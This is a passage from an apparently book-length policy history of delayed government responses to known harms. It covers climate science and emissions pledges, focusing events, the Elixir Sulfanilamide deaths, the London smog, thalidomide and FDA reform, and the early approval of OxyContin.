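A government that has approved a summary cannot easily reject it later. But the approval process gives every government a chance to weaken or delay the text. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait contested the finding of a human influence on climate, and delegates argued at length over which adjective should describe that influence before they settled on "discernible". Governments also control the timetable. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports uncertainty over whether the next IPCC assessment will be ready for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty.

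The IPCC attaches numbers to some of its words. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Its successive statements about the cause of the warming became steadily firmer:

| Report | Finding on the human role |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming roughly matches the models but could be natural |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
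| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the recent warming |
| 2007 | Very likely |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95 per cent) that people caused most of it |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that people have warmed the planet |

The wording became firmer slowly, and some projections turned out too low. Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues found in 2012 that satellites had measured sea level rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's best estimates were about 2. Julienne Stroeve and her colleagues reported in 2007 that September sea ice in the Arctic had shrunk by 7.8 per cent per decade since 1953, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in the models. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level left out future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model it. A reader who saw only the headline range could easily treat that missing contribution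 as zero.

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and critics punish a false alarm more than an understatement. But in 1990 the IPCC overestimated warming. Its best estimate was 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, and the actual rate since then has been about 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than it assumed. The evidence that scientists understate change is good for ice and sea level, but much weaker for average temperature.

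### The treaties and the path of emissions

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. They agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but rich countries accepted only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008–12. It set none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country submits a pledge, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try for 1.5°C.

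The UN Environment Programme compares these pledges with actual emissions every year. Its 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent, in warming effect, of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, far smaller than the uncertainty of 5.5 billion tonnes. Emissions from fossil fuels still rose. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

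| What governments do | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges in full, then make similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

Warming has about a two-thirds chance of staying below these projections, which appear in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The programme no longer considers it possible to avoid exceeding 1.5°C. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to only 11–15 per cent. Getting back down to 1.5°C would also mean taking some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, roughly eight years of current emissions.

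### Why governments accepted the science but made small cuts

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so slower growth in emissions still makes the problem worse. The IPCC's 2021 estimates imply a simple rule:

extra warming ≈ 0.45°C × trillions of tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted

At current rates, people emit about 0.2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide every five years, which adds 0.09°C of warming. The UN Environment Programme also estimates that a five-year delay adds around 0.1°C. Warming from carbon dioxide stops only when net emissions fall to about zero, and most countries are a long way from that.

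Olson's argument about large groups applies to countries too. Suppose a country can avoid a tonne of emissions for $50, preventing $200 of damage worldwide. If the country suffers 2 per cent of the world's damage, it pays $50 and gains $4. All countries would be better off if all made the cut, but each does better by leaving it to the others. Kyoto and Paris had no sanctions strong enough to change this calculation. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding poorer ones. Poorer countries answered that rich ones had produced most of the accumulated carbon dioxide, a dispute about fairness that physical science could not settle.

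Fossil fuels still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy, and power stations and steelworks last for decades. Anne Olhoff, chief scientific editor of the gap report, called the required change "a monstrous task" in Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. In 1962 the British cabinet accepted the findings on smoking but protected its tobacco revenue. Governments that depend on oil, coal or cheap electricity have much more to protect. Fossil fuel producers also kept disputing the science long after the IPCC reached firm conclusions.

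### How far policy lowered the projected path

Olhoff also believes that the world is far better placed to act than it was a decade ago. Projected warming under current policies fell by about 1°C between 2015 and her 2025 report. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher.

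*联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a report on the UN findings by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives evidence that policy contributed. Of 69 large falls in emissions between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of new or stronger climate policies. Solar and wind power prevented 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, and the world's renewable generating capacity grew three times as much between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters had expected in 2015.

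The count of 63 out of 69 is less impressive than it sounds. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues, who reported the same numbers in *Science* in 2024, searched about 1,500 policies in 41 countries. With so many policies, a fall in emissions could easily come within two years of one by chance, and most of the policies were not followed by a large fall. The evidence on renewables is stronger, because German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy created markets that helped make solar panels cheap. But those were national decisions, and some governments made them for reasons other than climate, so the treaties were only partly responsible.

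Some of the improvement also comes from changes in how warming is projected. Projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 gap report to 2.8°C in the 2025 report, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method. Treaties and national policies have probably reduced future warming, but by less than the full degree.

Pledges are also easy to withdraw. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries carried out their pledges, and a year later it expected 2.6°C. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, Olhoff attributed the increase to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to researchers revising past emissions upward.

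## Disasters as triggers for action on known harms

Governments accepted the science on smoking and climate change years before they did much about either. Some other stalled reforms became law after a disaster. Political scientists have tried to explain why this happens and to measure how often.

### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues describe in *During Disaster* (2021). The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the solutions specialists have already worked out. The politics stream covers which party is in power, what interest groups want and how politicians read the public mood. When the three meet, a window of opportunity opens, and advocates with a proposal ready can push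 it onto the government's agenda.

Kingdon thought that statistics and reports often fail to get a problem noticed without "a little push". The push may be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out that Kingdon's model has trouble explaining why many policies stay the same for decades. One proposed explanation is that a small group of agencies and interests often controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say.

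Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea so that researchers could test it. His *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

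Slow harms do not meet most of this definition. They are not sudden, most are not confined to one place or group, and specialists usually know about the damage long before the public does. There is no particular day when a legislator has to explain why nothing has been done.

Harms that build slowly can still prompt action. DeLeo and colleagues argue that gradual indicators and sudden events lie on a continuum, and that a fast enough rise in cases can trigger action as a disaster does. They also describe how American officials used the slow spread of avian influenza in the 2000s to revise their emergency plans and the liability rules for vaccines. But those officials already feared a pandemic, which would have been a disaster in the ordinary sense, and a slow loss of IQ points carries no similar threat.

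Campaigners therefore look for something visible to stand in for the missing event. During COVID-19, round numbers such as the 100,000th death drew more attention than the daily counts. In 1933 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a stronger drug law, but another law barred it from spending public money to influence Congress. It could still legally put on an exhibition, so its staff collected labels, advertisements and photographs of products they had little or no power to stop. A newspaper columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". One exhibit was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

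### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

The exhibition supported a bill that officials and legal advisers had drafted that spring to replace the food and drug law of 1906. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, describes the next five years in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overturn limits on the residue. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising. Most newspapers, which depended on that advertising, ignored the bill. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page once, when reporting a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

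In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against bacterial infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and began shipping it in September. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how patients, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks before dying of kidney failure. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

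Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the medicine, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. Selling an untested poison was legal, so the agency seized the medicine for misbranding, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

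President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after doctors first reported the deaths to the American Medical Association. Ballentine credits the deaths with hastening a bill that had stalled. Cavers agrees that they mattered but thinks there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. The deaths had a clearer effect on what the law contained. Cavers notes that none of the earlier versions would necessarily have prevented the disaster, because none required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Copeland introduced a clause requiring this within weeks, which began pre-market approval for drugs in the United States.

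The final act left out much of what its drafters had wanted. A separate law, which Congress finished in March 1938, five months after the deaths, kept control of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. Government grades for food quality had been dropped in 1934, when publishers objected that they would threaten the advertising of branded goods. The new clause also required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide.

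### The London smog and the Clean Air Act

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. Newspapers covered the stranded buses, the burglaries, the cancelled football and the cattle that died at the Smithfield show. According to HSJ, a British health service magazine, nobody understood how severe the smog had been until officials had compiled the death certificates.

Farran's *The Great London Smog of 1952* quotes figures that a peer gave the House of Lords. London had 2,484 deaths in the week of the smog and 1,523 in the week after, compared with about 945 in a normal week at that time of year. That is about 2,100 excess deaths over the two weeks. The official estimate for Greater London, a larger area, was about 4,000. London Museum's *The Great Smog of 1952* gives a total of 12,000 including later deaths, though smog is harder to separate from other causes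 over a longer period. All of these estimates required a baseline, which London had because registrars already counted deaths every week.

London's smoke was a known danger long before the 1952 smog. Parliament had passed laws against it in 1853, 1856 and 1891, and The National Archives' *The Great Smog of 1952* describes government scientists measuring pollution across the major cities in the early twentieth century. The old laws had little effect because officials had to prove that smoke was "black" or a nuisance, and factory owners could blame the chimneys of private houses. Smokeless zones, where residents could burn only smokeless fuel, were a better remedy. But a town needed its own Act of Parliament to create one, and between the Second World War and 1956 they covered only about 3,000 acres.

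Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, told the Commons in January 1953 that he saw no need for further general legislation. In a cabinet memorandum that November he wrote, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy". The government turned to face masks for the coming winter. By then, pressure from doctors, the press and members of Parliament had led to a committee under Sir Hugh Beaver, an engineer and industrialist. It reported that household fires were the largest source of smoke and that air pollution did £250 million of damage a year, not counting illness or death. In its final report of 1954 it recommended smoke control areas across the country, with grants to help people replace their fireplaces.

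The government still did not introduce a bill. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, introduced his own, based on Beaver's recommendations, and withdrew it when ministers promised a somewhat weaker one. The Clean Air Act received royal assent in July 1956, three years and seven months after the smog. The delay suggests that the smog contributed to the law mainly by giving its supporters an argument they could keep using for three years.

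The Act prohibited dark smoke from chimneys, with exceptions, and let local councils create smoke control areas. It did not cover sulphur or diesel fumes and set no air quality standard. Owners of existing furnaces could claim seven years' grace. Councils could also decline to act, and some denied that they were in a polluted area. By late 1959 only 183 of about 300 councils in the worst areas had submitted plans. London moved faster than most, and by 1969 smoke control covered more than 60 per cent of its buildings.

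### Whether disasters usually change policy

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 law, calls it a "commonplace assertion" that new regulation follows a crisis or scandal. Looking backward from known laws has the same flaw as doing so from known hazards, so a more useful test is to start with disasters and count how often policy changes afterward.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, ran such a test on 85 countries. Under a UN agreement, governments had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-prevention activities, such as early warning systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared those scores with a database of 10,976 floods, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural disasters since 1970. They calculated two numbers for each country:

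- severity = average harm in 2007–2011 ÷ long-term average harm
- policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011

The researchers measured harm in deaths, people affected and economic losses, and calculated the number of events in the same way. If disasters drive reform, countries that had an unusually bad few years should have improved more than the others.

Countries with unusually high disaster losses did not improve their policy scores more than others. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative on every measure, even after the researchers allowed for national income, starting scores and the type of disaster. Australia's disaster deaths were nearly three times its long-term average and Canada's were less than half, yet neither country's policy score changed by more than 0.05. Japan reported no change after the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. Chile, which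 also had exceptional losses, reported the second-largest improvement of all. The largest was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

The scores are a weak point because officials assessed their own work. Japan may also have had little room to improve, although the researchers found no sign that starting scores explained the overall result. The study also covered a short period, so a law that took as long as the Clean Air Act would have appeared in only part of the second period, or not at all. Every country in the sample had disasters, so although the study shows that worse-than-usual disasters bring no more reform than ordinary ones, it cannot show what governments would do without any disasters.

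Other tests measure attention, which is easier to shift. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of five diseases in the New York Times and the congressional record from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with the number of cases. Only COVID-19 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had a statistically significant effect on mentions in both. But the laws Congress passed in the first months of COVID-19 paid for testing, care and economic relief, and none was designed to prevent another pandemic.

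Kingdon's model can accommodate all this, since a disaster supplies only the problem and a law also needs a solution and political support. That makes the model hard to refute, because any outcome can be explained afterward by saying that the streams did or did not meet. It is more useful for listing what campaigners need to have ready than for predicting which disaster will produce a law.

### Correcting the harm on display

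A disaster draws attention to its visible harm. The deaths at the tetraethyl lead plants in 1924 led to a dispute about how to handle the concentrated additive safely, but lead remained in ordinary exhaust for another half-century. After 1956 the black smoke cleared from British cities, and Farran cites the view that this created a false sense of security while vehicle exhaust built up. Britain had about 4 million licensed vehicles in 1950 and 35 million in 2010. The government had no duty to set national air quality standards until 1995. Officials now estimate that air pollution causes the equivalent of 28,000 to 36,000 deaths a year in the UK, several times the official toll of the smog. Coroners hardly ever record it as a cause of death.

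The Clean Air Act also reduced a slow harm, because the smoke that killed thousands in one week had been giving people chronic bronchitis for generations. A disaster is most useful for correcting a slow harm when both have the same cause, because one measure then reduces both. The Act did not cover vehicle exhaust, which came from a different source.

Another risk is that pressure to "do something" can push politicians into hasty and disproportionate measures, as Nohrstedt and colleagues note. London's face masks were cheap and quick, but they did nothing to reduce the smoke. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 were a similar but much more expensive error, made before any disaster had happened.

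A bill written before a disaster reduces both risks, since its drafters have had time to decide what it should cover. While inspectors were still collecting the elixir, the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, reminded the public of two other dangerous drugs. Dinitrophenol was still blinding and killing people years after it went on sale, and cinchophen, a common painkiller, had caused deaths from liver damage. Neither had produced a comparable outcry. The clause that Congress added in response to the elixir applied only to new drugs, so it would not have covered either of them. But the 1933 bill already contained a broader rule against drugs that were dangerous when used as directed on the label, and that rule became law too. So did federal control of cosmetics and medical devices, which had played no part in the elixir deaths.

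## Thalidomide and the testing of drugs before sale

After the elixir deaths of 1937, the United States passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. West Germany had no effective rule of this kind in 1957, when the drug company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide there under the name Contergan. Customers, including pregnant women with nausea, could buy the sedative without a prescription. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, companies sold the drug in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe.

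The evidence for that claim was poor. *The History of Thalidomide* describes an early clinical report on 300 patients that had no placebo group and omitted how long patients took the drug. Animals tolerated huge doses, but mainly because they absorbed little of the drug.

### From nerve damage to birth defects

In December 1960 the British physician Leslie Florence reported in the *British Medical Journal* that some patients who had taken thalidomide for many months had developed tingling, first in the feet and then in the hands. German doctors had already noticed this nerve damage, which was sometimes permanent. West Germany later made the drug available only by prescription.

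Meanwhile, babies were being born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk, a defect called phocomelia. Two German doctors described the pattern in 1960, and others noticed more cases in 1961. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, questioned the mothers and found that most had taken Contergan. He told Grünenthal in November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his suspicion. In December the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote in *The Lancet* that nearly one in five babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe defects. A midwife at his hospital, Pat Sparrow, had apparently suspected the drug first.

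About 5,000 of the 10,000 or more injured children were born in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Many more died before birth.

### Why doctors found the cause in four years

Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 17 in every 10,000 newborns in Hamburg had these injuries, while other malformations had not increased. The injuries were normally so rare that many doctors had never seen a case, which made even a few alarming.

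The same number of extra cases of a common problem would probably have gone unnoticed. Suppose that 600 of every 10,000 babies in a city are underweight, and a drug adds 17 more. The number of cases varies from year to year by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number:

typical chance variation ≈ √600 ≈ 24

A year with 617 underweight babies would look ordinary. Thalidomide's effect on miscarriages was hidden in much the same way, and nobody knows how many it caused.

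Thalidomide's harm also appeared quickly. The drug did its damage within a few weeks in early pregnancy, and the baby was born about seven months later, when the mother could often still remember what she had taken. The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, was just as rare but took much longer to appear. American doctors gave it to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer that hardly ever occurs at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women. Eight patients were enough to expose the danger, but by then doctors had been prescribing the drug to pregnant women for more than twenty years.

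Four years was still a long time for birth defects as visible as those thalidomide caused. West Germany had no national register of birth defects, and the drug did not make the mothers noticeably ill. One investigator, H. Weicker, asked American medical centres whether they had seen similar cases, and only Cincinnati had. Grünenthal had given the impression that the drug was on sale throughout the United States, so Weicker concluded that thalidomide could not be responsible. In fact it was not on sale there, but a Cincinnati company was distributing samples. Like Robert Kehoe with lead, Weicker had misjudged who was exposed.

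### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day clock

That company, William S. Merrell, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960. Officials considered the application routine because it included glowing reports from Europe (Warsh, 2018). They gave it to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

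If the FDA did not object within 60 days, approval was automatic. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that Kelsey could reject the drug only with proof that it was unsafe. But she could declare the application incomplete, which required Merrell to submit more evidence. This put the burden of proof back on the company, as long as she could name specific gaps each time.

Three reviewers found gaps. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in the translated material. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked whether poor absorption explained the drug's apparent safety in animals. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports read more like testimonials than scientific studies.

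In early 1961 Kelsey came across Florence's letter about nerve damage and asked Merrell for more evidence. She later learned that Joseph Murray, the company's representative, had known about the letter and not told her. The nerve damage also made her think about pregnancy, because a few months of treatment could injure an adult and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. The only pregnant women Merrell had studied were late in pregnancy. The company was unwilling to do another study but offered to put a warning on the label. Murray argued that the drug was so widely used that any problem would already have been noticed.

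Merrell pressed for approval before Christmas, its best season for sedatives. On 30 November 1961, Murray telephoned to say that the German company was withdrawing the drug, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey never had to issue a final refusal. She had insisted on evidence about the drug's effects in pregnancy, which nobody had, but she had not predicted deformed limbs and was surprised by the news.

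Kelsey's caution probably spared thousands of children. At Hamburg's rate of 0.17 per cent, about 7,000 of the 4.2 million babies born in the United States each year would have had these injuries. The number in a first year of sales would probably have been lower, since the drug had taken several years to become popular in Germany. Kelsey was fortunate that Europeans had been taking it for three years, so their doctors had time to discover the damage while she waited. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), credits luck as well as her courage, and warns against designing a system that relies on either.

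### The samples

The 1938 law exempted drugs that were still under investigation, and hardly anyone supervised the tests. Merrell's sales staff told doctors that approval was close and that they need not keep careful records. Seidman reports that the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, including 624 reported as pregnant. An August 1962 press release, described in Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, gave a lower total of more than 15,000 patients, about a fifth of them women of childbearing age. It said that investigators had found no injured babies.

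The FDA eventually linked ten cases of phocomelia to Merrell's samples and at least seven to pills women had obtained abroad. Kelsey thought there could have been others, because doctors had kept poor records. In December 1961, Merrell sent its first warning letter only to the few dozen investigators named in its application. The FDA did not receive the full list of more than 1,000 doctors until late April 1962. Many of their patients did not know the drug was experimental.

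### How a bill about prices became a safety law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. Witnesses at his hearings complained that companies patented minor variations on old drugs, exaggerated their benefits and charged too much for them. Kefauver wanted to limit drug patents and to make companies prove that their products worked. By the summer of 1962, opponents had weakened his bill and it was close to failing.

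In July the *Washington Post* reporter Morton Mintz told the public about Kelsey's review. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that autumn, without the limits on patents. Seidman and an FDA history describe the main changes:

| | Under the 1938 law | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Safety | Safety, and "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that the drug works |
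| If the FDA takes no action | Automatic approval after 60 days | No sale until the FDA approves |
| Tests on people | Almost unsupervised | The company must first submit animal results and a plan |
| Patients in tests | Doctors need not tell them | Doctors must obtain consent, with some exceptions |
| Harmful reactions after sale | No general duty to report | Companies must report them to the FDA |

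Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the rule on proof of efficacy would not have stopped it, and the old law had already kept the drug off the American market. The new controls on testing dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. Senator Jacob Javits added the consent requirement late in the debate, after the survey of Merrell's doctors showed how little patients had known.

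Still, requiring proof of efficacy can protect people from undiscovered dangers. A controlled trial in Chicago found in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage. If the FDA had been able to act on that result, far fewer women would have taken the drug before anyone knew that it caused cancer.

### Britain's yellow cards

Britain had allowed companies to sell thalidomide without official review. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and manufacturers agreed not to sell new medicines without its approval. In 1964 the committee began sending doctors yellow reply-paid cards for reporting suspected side effects.

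Doctors could send in a card if they only suspected that a drug had caused a reaction, and the committee looked for patterns across the cards. During the 1960s, reports of blood clots in women taking contraceptive pills contributed to official advice to prescribe pills with less oestrogen. But the cards record illnesses without showing how many other people took the same drug safely. Doctors also fail to report most reactions. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from several countries and found that typically about 94 per cent went unreported.

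Doctors are least likely to report an injury that they do not connect with a drug. Practolol, a heart medicine that went on sale in Britain in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes. The committee received hardly any reports of this until specialists published their cases in the mid-1970s, and then it received many. Practolol never went on sale in the United States, so Americans avoided the eye damage but also went without a drug that reduced deaths after heart attacks in a 1975 trial.

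### The argument over lost medicines

Delaying a medicine can also cause slow, diffuse harm. The people who die because of the delay seldom know that the medicine exists, and no doctor can identify them afterward.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted drugs containing a single active chemical that no company had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 and 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948–62, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

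He also tested whether patients were better off without the missing drugs. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them, but it hardly did. His estimates for 1970 were:

- benefits lost because fewer useful drugs appeared: $300–400 million a year
- higher prices because of weaker competition: about $50 million a year
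- money saved on ineffective drugs: at most $100–150 million a year, which he then cut by more than half because buyers gradually abandoned such drugs anyway

The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs. These figures excluded the law's effect on safety, which Peltzman analysed separately. He concluded that including it increased the net loss, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative.

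Other researchers described an American "drug lag" behind Europe. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached Britain first or never reached the United States. Peltzman used Wardell's data to show that the United States had introduced 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but about half as many in 1966–71.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his equation could not explain. Researchers might have exhausted the easier discoveries of the 1950s, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought it would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Introductions of new drugs had already fallen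 from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounted for that fall, but he had fitted it to only 15 years of data.

FDA officials replied at first that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this, since most experts' lists of such drugs showed a decline. They then compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules and similar companies. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but about twice as steeply in the United States. The law therefore probably reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman believed.

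Peltzman may also have underestimated the waste. He acknowledged that his sample left out combinations of existing drugs, the products that medical experts criticised most. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962, including many combinations, and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

The lag shrank after 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. This is good evidence that some of the earlier delay was unnecessary, but it does not show that the FDA could have required less proof. *Peltzman Revisited* finds enormous benefits from the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, but those vaccines had still been through trials with tens of thousands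 of volunteers.

### What trials before sale can miss

Testing before sale works well when a harm is common and appears quickly, and when researchers look for it in the right people. At the rate McBride reported, nearly one in five, a trial of 20 women who took thalidomide in early pregnancy would have had about a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one injured baby (1 − 0.8²⁰). Such a trial would be unethical, but later studies of pregnant rabbits revealed the same danger.

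Rarer harms need far more people. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials before approval, the chance of seeing a side effect falls quickly as it becomes rarer:

| Rate of the side effect | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 people | Cases if 10 million people take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 |

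A single case of illness in someone taking a drug is informative only if the illness is otherwise very rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of people in some age group have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 1.5 per cent. In a year-long trial with 1,500 people taking the drug and 1,500 taking a placebo, the expected number of heart attacks would be about 22 among those taking the drug and 15 among those taking the placebo. Chance could easily produce that difference, yet among 10 million users the drug would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks a year.

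A larger trial could detect the heart attacks, but not a harm like that of DES, which took about twenty years to appear. Many people would die if regulators held back every drug for twenty years, so they have to approve some drugs without knowing their long-term effects, then monitor the people who take them.

Other harms depend on how many people use a drug. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic as its use spreads, and a trial with a few thousand patients cannot show how quickly that will happen across a country. Researchers in a trial choose the patients, control the dose and count the pills, but after approval, doctors can prescribe the drug for other conditions and patients can pass it on, as many did with the painkiller OxyContin.

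## Prescription opioids and the failure of drug regulators

The painkiller OxyContin reached American patients through the regulatory system that Congress had strengthened after thalidomide. The FDA reviewed the drug before sale, and state boards licensed the doctors who prescribed it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also limited how much of its active ingredient, oxycodone, companies could make, because oxycodone is an opioid. Opioid overdoses still killed more than 300,000 Americans between 2000 and 2017.

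### The approval of OxyContin

Purdue Pharma designed OxyContin to release oxycodone gradually, so that patients could take it every twelve hours instead of every six. This meant each tablet could hold much more of the drug than an ordinary one. The FDA approved it in December 1995 for moderate to severe pain lasting "more than a few days", a description broad enough to include back pain and arthritis as well as cancer.

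The approved label also stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", but Purdue had no clinical study showing this. Purdue's application had not claimed that OxyContin was safer than other painkillers, according to the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that accompanied a Purdue company's 2007 guilty plea in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. The FDA's medical review found OxyContin about as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone, and the reviewer added, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

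FDA officials later explained to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, that they had believed drug abusers wanted a fast, intense effect, which a slowly absorbed tablet would not give (*Prescription Drugs*, 2003). In testimony in 2002, the FDA also cited MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which had been on sale for years without significant reports of abuse. But Purdue had at first promoted MS Contin for cancer pain, and it spent 6 to 12 times as much promoting OxyContin in that drug's first six years as it had on MS Contin. MS Contin's record came from a smaller group of very ill patients, so it was weak evidence about a drug prescribed for back pain.

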